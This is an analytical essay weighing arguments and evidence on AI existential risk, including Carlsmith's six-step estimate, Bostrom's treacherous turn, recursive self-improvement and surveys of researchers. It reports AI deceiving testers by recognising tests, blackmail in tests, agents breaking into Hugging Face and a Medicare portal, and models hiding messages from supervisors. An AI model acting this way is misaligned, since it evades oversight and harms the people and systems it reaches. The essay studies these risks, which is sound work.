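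Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his case needs no deeper theory than this. If later models keep improving, they will at some point pass humans. He grants that AI is "spiky", better than people at some things and worse at others, but expects it to eventually overtake them even where it is weak. He admits that progress will level off one day, but sees no reason to think it will do so at the current level or shortly before human level.

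He also has evidence that the abilities go together. Models that translate well also tend to write better sonnets and make better forecasts. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. Psychologists have found something similar in humans, and even in rats.

Alexander illustrates what he thinks is wrong with Pinker's argument with a spoof paper from 2017 that "proves" machines can never be larger than humans. The paper argues that size is not a single quantity, since a snake is long but not tall. But a cruise ship is still bigger than a person, even though size can be measured in more than one way.

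Alexander wins this part of the argument. Pinker's record strengthens his case, since by Alexander's account Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that the models would get much better, and they did. But the cruise ship example shows only that an AI could be more intelligent than we are in every way that matters, not how much power the extra intelligence would bring. A sceptic could more promisingly argue that intelligence has diminishing returns. The writer Richard Hanania made that the subject of an article, which led to the email exchange with Pinker that he published in *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*.

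Pinker's point that experiments take time also holds, since even a brilliant machine would have to wait for cells to grow and drug trials to finish. This counts against a takeoff over a weekend, especially if the machine needs to discover new things about the physical world. It counts much less against a disaster in general, because an AI can be dangerous without knowing everything, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face were.

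Pinker also argues that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. In a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he had already mocked the idea that a clever tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that he had missed instrumental convergence, the idea behind Omohundro's basic drives. A person who wants to cure malaria and a person who wants to be president both need money and allies, and an AI might likewise seek power as a means to its goal, without any lust for it. Pinker is right that intelligence alone doesn't give a system goals, but his opponents need only assume that somebody will, as companies already do when they build agents.

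He also objects to the length of the reasoning. In a 2023 statement that appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained of people who lay out a chain of abstract argument, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Long chains do deserve suspicion. If an argument has five steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only about 33% likely:

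$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

But 33% is roughly the top of Alexander's range for extinction. To bring the result down to 1%, each step would have to be about 40% likely, so Pinker needs the assumptions to be much worse than dubious.

Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, gives that range as one in five to one in three. He calls such estimates "moods with decimal points", a phrase that earns a point in Hollis Robbins's (2026) satirical *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. Pinker is right that nobody has a formula for the probability of extinction, and Alexander's numbers have varied. But "preposterous" also expresses a mood, and it implies a probability close to zero, which Pinker would find just as hard to calculate.

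Pinker is less careful about dates in his November essay. He opens with the scenario *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, and remarks that 2027 is only about six weeks away and was the year its writers thought most likely. In the passage he quotes, the AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030, but a reader might take 2027 as the writers' date for the end of the world.

### Careless for other reasons

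Someone who thinks extinction talk is nonsense can still believe that AI companies behave irresponsibly, as Pinker does. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of his first letter, he admits that he underestimated language models and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release them. The summary also calls it ironic that many of the people driving the race come from the group that had warned about it. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyber attacks and badly constrained AI agents seriously. He wants careful safety engineering, with independent oversight and legal liability, and thinks talk of doom does nothing to achieve these.

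Zack Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, goes further and argues that the companies' fear of superintelligence makes ordinary security worse. His example is an OpenAI agent that breached a portal belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. He considers this a mundane danger that the companies neglect because they are fixated on a coming "machine god". The Korea Times also attributes such incidents mainly to flaws in oversight and engineering, and recommends standard remedies such as better-sealed test environments and constant monitoring.

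The newspaper offers this as a reason not to panic, but it also reflects badly on the companies. If known precautions would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, then OpenAI failed to take them. Singal notes that OpenAI did not realize what its agents had done until Hugging Face told it. This accusation of negligence does not depend on superintelligence being possible.

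## Whether AGI built with present methods would probably be catastrophic

Goertzel had asked for a rigorous argument for the Scary Idea, and in 2012 Muehlhauser admitted that nobody had published one that satisfied him. Since then Nick Bostrom has made a case in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in a long report (2021), and Yudkowsky and Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Carlsmith's argument is the most careful of the three, and he doesn't conclude that catastrophe is likely. Yudkowsky and Soares do, but their argument leaves out steps.

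### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom starts from the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He adds instrumental convergence, the idea behind Omohundro's basic drives.

He also describes what he calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI could mislead the people testing it by cooperating while it is weak, and cooperating better as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to strike and win. In other examples, an AI follows its instructions with terrible results. If people tell it to make them smile, it paralyses their faces into permanent grins, and if they then forbid it to interfere with their facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that moves those muscles.

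Brundage (2015) found Bostrom's book clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier writing on long-term AI risks. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, agreed that Bostrom had presented the Scary Idea more rigorously than anyone at the Institute, but thought his arguments were no stronger than theirs.

Goertzel's main complaint is that Bostrom hedges. Bostrom writes that a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents will probably pursue the same instrumental aims, and Goertzel asks whether that means 90% of them or 0.01%. He reads the chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" as concluding only that nobody can rule doom out. He also gives little weight to what is possible "in principle", pointing out that the laws of thermodynamics allow a person's head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken, and nobody worries about that.

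The chicken is a poor comparison, because physicists can explain why it is extremely unlikely, and nobody can explain why an AI indifferent to people is unlikely. But Goertzel is right that Bostrom explains how a superintelligence might kill us without showing that it probably would, so *Superintelligence* meets only part of Goertzel's demand.

Goertzel also makes some concessions to Bostrom and Yudkowsky in his review. He tends to agree with four of the six core beliefs he attributes to them. One of the four is that an AGI that starts with human-friendly goals and can freely rewrite itself will probably stop pursuing those goals eventually. He also expects superintelligence to follow human-level AGI within years rather than decades.

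The only belief he mostly rejects is the last, that a superintelligence with little sympathy for human values would quite likely end the human race. He suggests it might go elsewhere and leave us alone, and that we can no more predict what it will do than ants can predict what settlers will do to their colonies. In his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares ten years later, he stressed that people will start their AGIs off with good goals, but this is much less reassuring if friendly goals probably won't last.

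### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out the argument in steps and gives a probability for each. He wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from power over people.

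He made six claims about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability that assumes the claims above it are true. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all six are true.

| Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
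| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third claim, about alignment, is the most relevant to AI researchers. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would not seek power in any situation, but he was much less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaves well in the situations it actually encounters. He also thought that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, was far short of the permanent defeat of humanity.

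His 5% is not directly comparable with the Scary Idea, which is about what happens *if* people build AGI. Carlsmith's total includes futures in which nobody can build these systems or has much reason to. Leaving those out means dividing by the 52% in the second row:

$$0.051 / 0.52 \approx 0.10$$

So his original numbers imply about a 10% chance of catastrophe once such systems are feasible and people have strong reasons to build them. That is frightening, but far from "highly likely". To get above 50%, the claims about alignment, damage and loss of power would each need a probability of a little over 80%.

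In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He did not give new probabilities for the steps, but doubling the alignment figure to 80% would be enough to produce the new total. In November 2025 he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology would destroy humanity's entire future (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). That could mean 10% or 90%, though he would presumably have been more specific if he meant 90%.

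Carlsmith warned readers not to take his original numbers too seriously. Low guesses for the steps gave a total of about 1%, and high guesses gave about 40%. He admitted that his best guess moved between 1% and 10% partly "depending on my mood", which supports Pinker, who dismisses such estimates as moods. The numbers are still useful, because a critic can use them to see which step to attack and how much the answer would change.

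*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem may push estimates of catastrophe down. Carlsmith lists things that must go wrong for catastrophe to happen and multiplies their probabilities, so a longer list tends to give a lower estimate. If one instead listed the things that must go right before humanity is reliably safe, the same multiplication would lower the estimated chance of safety.

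Carlsmith had foreseen some of this. He tried a version with three steps instead of six, and versions that estimated the chance of avoiding disaster, and still put the chance of catastrophe at about 5%. But he admitted that he was already used to his six numbers, so this was not much of a test. He also called his total a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the six claims were false.

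Which list is better depends on whether ordinary commercial engineering tends to produce safe AI. If it does, it makes sense to ask what would have to go wrong, and if not, what would have to go right. Answering that question requires evidence about AI systems, because the arithmetic can't settle it.

Carlsmith's report largely meets Goertzel's demand for an argument with clear premises that people can dispute one at a time. But Goertzel could accept every number in it and still reject the Scary Idea.

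### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a claim very close to the Scary Idea. Their claim is about superintelligence rather than AGI in general, and it covers only superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*).

This limit makes their argument more concrete than Bostrom's. They argue that training a model towards behaviour a company likes is not the same as making it want what the company wants. They also argue that every existing plan to prevent extinction is bound to fail. In one of their stories, an AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, which people then need the AI to cure. The Argument's reviewer explains that the story is meant to show that something much cleverer than us would have many ways to win, not to predict this particular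 disaster.

The reviewer was unsure, both before and after reading the book, whether developers could shape an AI's wants well enough to keep it from killing us. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains of "premises that aren't fully explained" and finds the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing. Kraus (2025) gives his verdict in the title of his review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. So the book states the conclusion Goertzel wanted somebody to defend, but without the rigorous argument he asked for.

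### What models learn from us

One fear in 2010 was that programmers would settle for crude approximations of human values. That fear now looks partly out of date, because language models learn a great deal about those values from what people write. A current chatbot answers "make us smile" with a joke, and it can explain what is wrong with paralysing people's faces into a smile.

Goertzel deserves some credit for suggesting in 2015 that the problem in Bostrom's examples applied to AIs with explicitly programmed goals, and that a different kind of AI might absorb human values by interacting with people.

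An AI can know what people value without caring about it. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI programmed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent will make it better at losing. It won't decide that it should win, or that it should drop chess and help the poor, even after it has learned exactly what humans mean by "good".

Companies don't have full control over how their models behave. The Argument's reviewer mentions a Microsoft chatbot that threatened and tried to seduce a *New York Times* reporter, and OpenAI's repeated attempts to find the right amount of flattery for ChatGPT. When suicidal young people confided in chatbots, some of the chatbots responded well, but others discouraged them from getting help, which no company wanted its product to do.

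The blackmail in tests and the attack on Hugging Face look more like the behaviour Bostrom feared. The reviewer also describes models that can send another model a hidden message, such as the name of a favourite animal, in what looks like an ordinary string of numbers. This makes it harder to supervise AIs by reading what they write to each other.

Carlsmith now helps Anthropic write the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. In his 2025 post, he is more sympathetic to the view that building an AI that obeys its instructions is harder than writing them, since anyone can write "rule number 1: seriously, do not take over the world".

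The evidence supports an important part of the critics' case, that present methods don't reliably produce models that stay within the limits people set. But cheating on a test is very different from wanting to get rid of humanity, and the same methods produce models that behave well across a wide range of ordinary tasks. The evidence doesn't establish Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a superintelligence would *almost surely* want something lethal.

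### Why good behaviour proves so little

If the treacherous turn is a real possibility, we would expect a dangerous AI to behave well while it is weak, so good behaviour at that stage is very little evidence that an AI is safe.

Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is treacherous. A safe model passes a safety test 99% of the time. A treacherous model recognizes the test and passes 95% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is treacherous becomes

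$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.99} \approx 9.6\%$$

The test has barely changed the probability that the model is treacherous. If a treacherous model couldn't recognize the test and passed only 20% of the time, that probability would be about 2%, and the test would have been well worth running.

So it matters a lot whether models can tell when they are being tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats it as a precondition for the danger that some AIs would know they are AIs and whether they are in training or in use. In 2026, Coxon told reporters that models detect tests and reason about them. One of Carlsmith's reasons in 2021 for putting the alignment problem at only 40% was that ordinary testing should reveal many faults, provided the AI wasn't successfully deceiving anyone, but that reason is now weaker.

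Mechanize's founders object that a theory like this can explain away any amount of good behaviour. In 2015, Goertzel saw no reason to expect treacherous turns to be especially likely. He proposed experimenting on AIs below human level to find out under what conditions they turn on people, and whether their relationship with their creators makes a difference.

The blackmail tests are a crude version of that experiment, and their results give some support to the worry. If a model behaved well whenever it believed nobody was watching, that would be better evidence against it.

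Even that evidence might not apply to a superintelligence. Today's models still need people, so we can't see what they would do if they had a good opportunity to overthrow us. Bad behaviour in today's models might not carry over either, since developers can train against the faults they see. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that training strongly against visible power-seeking would help a lot, but it might also teach a clever model to hide its power-seeking.

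### Does a superintelligence need goals of its own?

Many people who aren't afraid of superintelligence imagine a much better ChatGPT, which answers a question about cancer or clean energy and then waits for the next one. Yudkowsky and Soares assume, without much argument, that nobody can build such a system soon.

They have a good case about what companies are building, even if they may be wrong about what is possible. Companies already sell agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Some agents have run vending machines and organized events, though not very well. When the reviewer asked one to modify a computer game, the result was flawless on the first try. Companies want AI employees that can do everything a human employee does. Carlsmith allowed a 20% chance that people would have no strong incentive to build planning systems, perhaps because collections of specialized tools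 would do the work instead, but that looks less likely now.

Goertzel made a different objection in 2015, arguing that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had mistaken the dangers of one kind of AI, which tries to maximize a reward, for dangers of AI in general. He preferred "open-ended" intelligence, which develops and reorganizes itself along with its surroundings. This may be a good defence of his own project, but it is a weak defence of the large companies, which use rewards to train their models.

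He also doubted that powerful AIs would keep their original goals. If AIs competed, he argued, the winners would be those willing to create the most powerful successors they could, however different those successors were from themselves. He thought such a contest unlikely, but if it happened, we would have no more reason to expect the goals of an AI that cared about people to survive than those of any other AI. Goertzel's argument makes Bostrom's picture of a single-minded AI less convincing, but it gives us no reason to think AGI would be safer.

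### Whether AI can speed up its own improvement

Even if AGI arrives soon, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't apply until a person or an AI builds a superintelligence. AI companies say their models are already helping with AI research. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. The company also says its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI says the share of its research computing going to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

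Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draw on these reports to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Fast progress alone doesn't show it, because companies are also adding researchers and chips. Even fully automating research might not produce it, because AI researchers, like human ones, could slow down if each new idea is harder to find than the last.

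The basic loop is simple. More capable AI contributes more to research, research produces better algorithms, and better algorithms make AI more capable. For each link, Cunningham and colleagues use an elasticity, which measures the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

$$(\text{research} \to \text{algorithms}) \times (\text{capability} \to \text{research}) \times (\text{algorithms} \to \text{capability}) > 1$$

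They estimate that the link from research to algorithms is about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been roughly tripling each year. They estimate the link from algorithms to capability at about 6.5, using a scale they derive from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests. They have almost no direct evidence about the link from capability to research, so they calculate how strong it would need to be:

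$$1 \times x \times 6.5 > 1 \quad \Rightarrow \quad x > 0.15$$

On their scale, this means each extra point on the index must make research about 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Then they make a rough comparison with what has happened. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped programmers at all. If productivity has really quadrupled since then, the average gain per point is

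$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%$$

This is below the 15% threshold, which the engineers would have reached only by reporting roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times when it surveyed technical workers. With those figures, the same formula gives only 2% to 4% per point.

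But 9% is an average over about a year and a half, and the gains are probably growing. If each of the first eight points had added 3% and each of the last eight 15%, the total would still be close to fourfold, but the loop would already have reached the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress does not seem to be sustaining its own acceleration now, but might in the near future.

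It might also be hard to notice when this starts. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a "reproduction number" that, like Yudkowsky's $k$, has to be above 1 for improvements to build on each other. The process can begin before anybody sees progress speed up, just as an epidemic can begin with a few cases. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, so the companies' impressive reports don't show that it has passed 1.

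The loop might stall for lack of chips to test new ideas. Many past improvements in algorithms helped mainly in very large models, so a brilliant AI researcher might discover methods that nobody has enough computing power to use. The loop might also stall if skills develop unevenly, with AI accelerating in coding and mathematics but improving slowly at messier work. Models generally beat people who spend 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem, but do badly at complex debugging.

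For now, the evidence favours Goertzel's expectation of fairly gradual progress over a hard takeoff. But we can't tell from measurements of today's models how much faster research will go with stronger ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and a later step could help even more.

A gradual takeoff doesn't refute Carlsmith's argument either, since he deliberately avoided relying on a sudden one. A gradual takeoff would give people more time to make mistakes and recover from them.

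### Could people correct the mistakes?

Carlsmith can imagine humans containing AIs even after the AIs have stolen money, seized infrastructure or manipulated large numbers of people. After a serious incident, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws or sign treaties. He points out that accidents helped turn the United States and other countries away from nuclear power, and that people have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons.

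AI would be harder to deal with than a damaged reactor, though. Radioactive waste is difficult to clean up, but it doesn't resist the cleanup as a misaligned AI would. Such an AI might also behave well for years after its release because it would lose an open fight, then turn against people once other failures had thrown the world into enough confusion. If safe methods cost more or make an AI less capable, companies that use them may also lose business to companies that don't.

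The incidents of 2026 fall far below Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold. This counts against the claim that every plan is doomed, because people still have time to learn from survivable failures. But if AIs become better at hiding their faults than people are at finding them, success with today's systems will be a poor guide to later ones. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either side on whether AGI built with present methods would probably be catastrophic.

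### From proofs to safety cases

The Singularity Institute once hoped for a mathematical proof that an AI was Friendly. In 2015, Goertzel wrote that MIRI had hired a stream of excellent young mathematicians to work on theorems inspired by Yudkowsky's ideas. He found their work interesting but noted that none of the theorems yet had practical implications.

Yudkowsky now seems to have little hope. On 1 April 2022 he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but he began it by writing that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard", as Kraus recounts.

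The way developers build AI has also made a proof harder to imagine. A mathematician can at least study the instructions in a conventional program, which somebody wrote for a reason. Developers don't individually choose the billions of numbers in a large neural network, and they can't say what most of those numbers do.

Some people still hope to switch to a different design. One reader who commented on Goertzel's 2025 essay thinks neural networks are essentially impossible to align well enough, because they are grown rather than crafted, and is working on a plan for "Gold-Standard" AGI. The reader's first paper has had more than 800 downloads and, by their own account, serious feedback from one person.

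A safety case, the more practical successor to a proof, is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write safety cases for things like nuclear plants, which nobody can prove will never fail. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI asked for something similar at the New York City Council's hearing.

Carlsmith's report shows what such a case might contain. He distinguishes between controlling an AI's capabilities, its circumstances and its objectives. A company could argue that its model is too weak to do serious harm, that people would catch it if it tried, or that it wouldn't try. For example, a model that can't write working malware won't take over a network, whatever its objectives. If it can write malware, the company might restrict it to computers with no outside connection and have people check everything it does.

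These arguments get weaker as the AI gets more capable. A superintelligence would not be too weak to be dangerous. Its supervisors may not understand what they are checking, and it may find ways out that they never thought of. The company then has to rely mainly on the claim that the AI wouldn't try to cause harm, and passing tests is weak evidence of that if the AI knows when it is being tested.

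Holden Karnofsky, who had once questioned the Institute's idea of a hard takeoff, described in an interview what he would do if he ran an AI company. Speaking for himself, he said he would see no good reason to pause even a very powerful AI, given a strong enough case that it wasn't trying to take over the world. He would stop if he saw concrete signs that it was malign and could do unlimited harm. Between those extremes, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve. That may be a sensible way to run a company, but it means a developer might go ahead without a convincing safety case.

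Goertzel was probably right that nobody could prove a practical AGI safe, but his critics are right that nobody has found an adequate substitute for proof in the case of superintelligence. Carlsmith spent much of 2025 working on what he considers the most promising plan, which he also calls "the concept of a plan". Under this plan, either people get lucky and don't need major scientific advances quickly, or they get AIs that are not yet superintelligent to solve the problem for them. He worries that people will have little experience with those AIs and that the AIs' work may be flawed in many ways. He still thinks better of the plan than some of its prominent critics do, but says it is "nowhere near good enough" and that working through the details made him more pessimistic.

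## What AGI developers believe about the danger and do about it

A developer who can't prove that an AGI is safe can still take the danger seriously, for instance by paying people to study it or by stopping when tests go badly. Goertzel objected when people accused him of ignoring safety, and Amodei has listed decisions that he thinks show Anthropic's care. If developers generally behave like this, the charge of recklessness is weaker, though careful developers can still move too fast. Most of the evidence that they behave this way comes from the developers themselves.

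### Which AGI projects worked on safety

For *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum 2017), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute tried to find every active AGI project in the world. He searched eleven technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, two online lists and Google. He found 45 projects in 30 countries, and most of the projects were not active on safety.

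Three years later, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the survey in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. They added suggestions from readers and searches of Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code. They found 72 projects. They also found that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017, so Baum had missed more than a third of those active that year.

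They called a project "active" on safety if it had dedicated efforts to address the problem, "moderate" if it acknowledged the problem but had no such efforts, and "dismissive" if it argued that the concerns were wrong.

| Stance on safety | 2017, first search | 2017, wider search | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Nothing found | 26 | 39 | 38 |
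| Total | 45 | 70 | 72 |

In 2020, only a quarter of the projects had people or work devoted to safety, as far as outsiders could tell. Fitzgerald and colleagues think their data strongly suggest "widespread neglect of safety".

That may be too harsh, because the researchers found no statement either way for more than half of the projects. Thirty of the 72 had about five full-time people or fewer, and the smallest seem to have been one person's hobby. Somebody who writes AGI code at weekends may worry a lot about safety without publishing anything about it. But a company can also put up a web page about safety without doing much. They also counted a project as active if it did some safety work, even while arguing that other people's concerns were misguided.

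A count of projects also gives a hobbyist's project the same weight as DeepMind. The largest projects had more than 100 times as many staff as the smallest. Two of the four largest were DeepMind and OpenAI, which were working together on AGI safety research at the time, and the other two were attempts to simulate the brain. For anyone worried about who would build AGI, those four mattered much more than the other 68.

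Goertzel and Wang, who were among those accused in the early dispute, both had projects (OpenCog and NARS) among the thirty with at least moderate engagement with safety. Academic projects were only slightly less likely than corporate ones to reach that level, although Fitzgerald and colleagues single out academics for neglecting safety. Five of the 13 purely academic projects did so (38%), compared with 19 of the 42 purely corporate ones (45%).

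Their list left out deep learning teams, who train large neural networks, unless the teams said they were trying to build AGI. They also checked seven large technology companies, including Amazon and Apple, and found no AGI projects. Their results therefore describe the old AGI community much better than the industry that has since adopted its goal.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers four times. The sample sizes below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

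| Survey | Respondents | Median probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% |

The meaning of "disaster" varies from row to row. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which respondents split 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of very advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median was 5% for "extremely bad" and 20% for "extremely good". AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) also reports a median of 5% for "extremely bad".

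The figure for 2023 comes from a different question, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question in a survey at Harvard, gives the median as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The mean was much higher because some researchers gave very high answers.

AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026, about twenty-one months after collecting the answers. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, Grace's team wrote to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals. They received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The median estimate of the probability of extinction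 or similarly severe disempowerment was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

These averages hide a lot of disagreement. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. A smaller poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet also found wide disagreement. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk by 2050 at 60% to 80%, others thought the evidence for a catastrophe was very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate.

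In 2023, AI Impacts found that 68% of the researchers it surveyed thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

### Is the famous 10% right?

Scher's figure of 10% for the chance that AI kills everyone matches the number in the December 2024 survey, but the survey question covered permanent loss of power as well as death. Someone who expected humans to survive under the control of machines could have answered 10% while thinking extinction very unlikely.

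The median also barely reached 10%. When the researchers combined three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave a probability of at least 10%. If one or two more people in every hundred had answered below 10%, the median would have fallen too, and it might have dropped to 5% because people tend to answer questions like this with round numbers. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3% between the last two surveys, so it would be misleading to say that researchers became twice as afraid.

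A bigger problem is who chose to reply. When Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. The response rate was 15% then and has since fallen to 10%.

Suppose the people who didn't reply were only half as likely as the others to put the risk at 10% or more. The share of all the invited researchers who hold that view would then be

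$$0.10 \times 51\% + 0.90 \times 25.5\% \approx 28\%$$

In that case the true median would be well below 10%, but more than a quarter of the field would still see a risk of that size. Nobody knows whether the 90% who did not answer differ this much, or in which direction. Such effects can be large. In the Harvard survey, people who had chosen to attend the event gave a mean of 50.5% beforehand, about three times the mean among AI researchers, a gap the paper attributes partly to self-selection.

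Some critics distrust the people running the surveys. One, quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, objects to the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has put a lot of effort into AI risk. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments *against* AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. The critics' suspicion is a reason to check the surveys' wording and sampling, which anyone can do.

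The wording of the question matters. In the latest survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. But when Grace's team asked when machines could take over every *occupation*, the answer was 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the dates should be close together, but they are 56 years apart and Grace's team can't fully explain why. If wording can move a forecast by half a century, the difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of extinction doesn't mean very much.

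"Researchers typically put the risk of a catastrophe as bad as extinction at around 5% to 10%" is a fair summary of the people who answered. Using it against the builders of AGI requires assuming that they hold similar views, because most of the respondents are not the people Coxon accused. Grace's team think their sample contains too few people from the frontier companies, which publish less than they used to at the conferences where the team looked for names.

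The spread of answers also matters for blame, since a researcher who says 25% and keeps building AGI is easier to call reckless than one who sincerely says 2%. But one of Hanania's readers points out that some of the optimists surely expect governments to ban AI or restrict it severely. A researcher who says 2% for that reason is counting on governments to stop or restrict the industry, and can't use the 2% as an argument against regulating it.

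### Do researchers think the field does enough?

In the December 2024 survey, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more AI safety research. This share seems to have grown. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to prioritize safety more, up from 47% in the 2016 survey.

Numbers like these are better evidence against the claim that the field takes safety seriously than for it, although people sometimes cite them in its support. Somebody who wants much more safety research presumably thinks there is too little. The 72% may have admirable opinions, but most of them work on something other than safety.

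"Safety" can also mean something other than preventing extinction. The 2021 paper defined it as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. A researcher who wants self-driving cars to recognize cyclists would support that. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 46% said the same about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers named their main worry in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. These results are consistent, because people can take a risk seriously without it being their main worry.

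The researchers were also divided about slowing down. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%.

Opinion may have shifted by the autumn of 2026, perhaps because of that summer's events. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because "frontier AI" is narrower than AI in general, and somebody can want OpenAI to slow down while hoping for faster progress in medical imaging.

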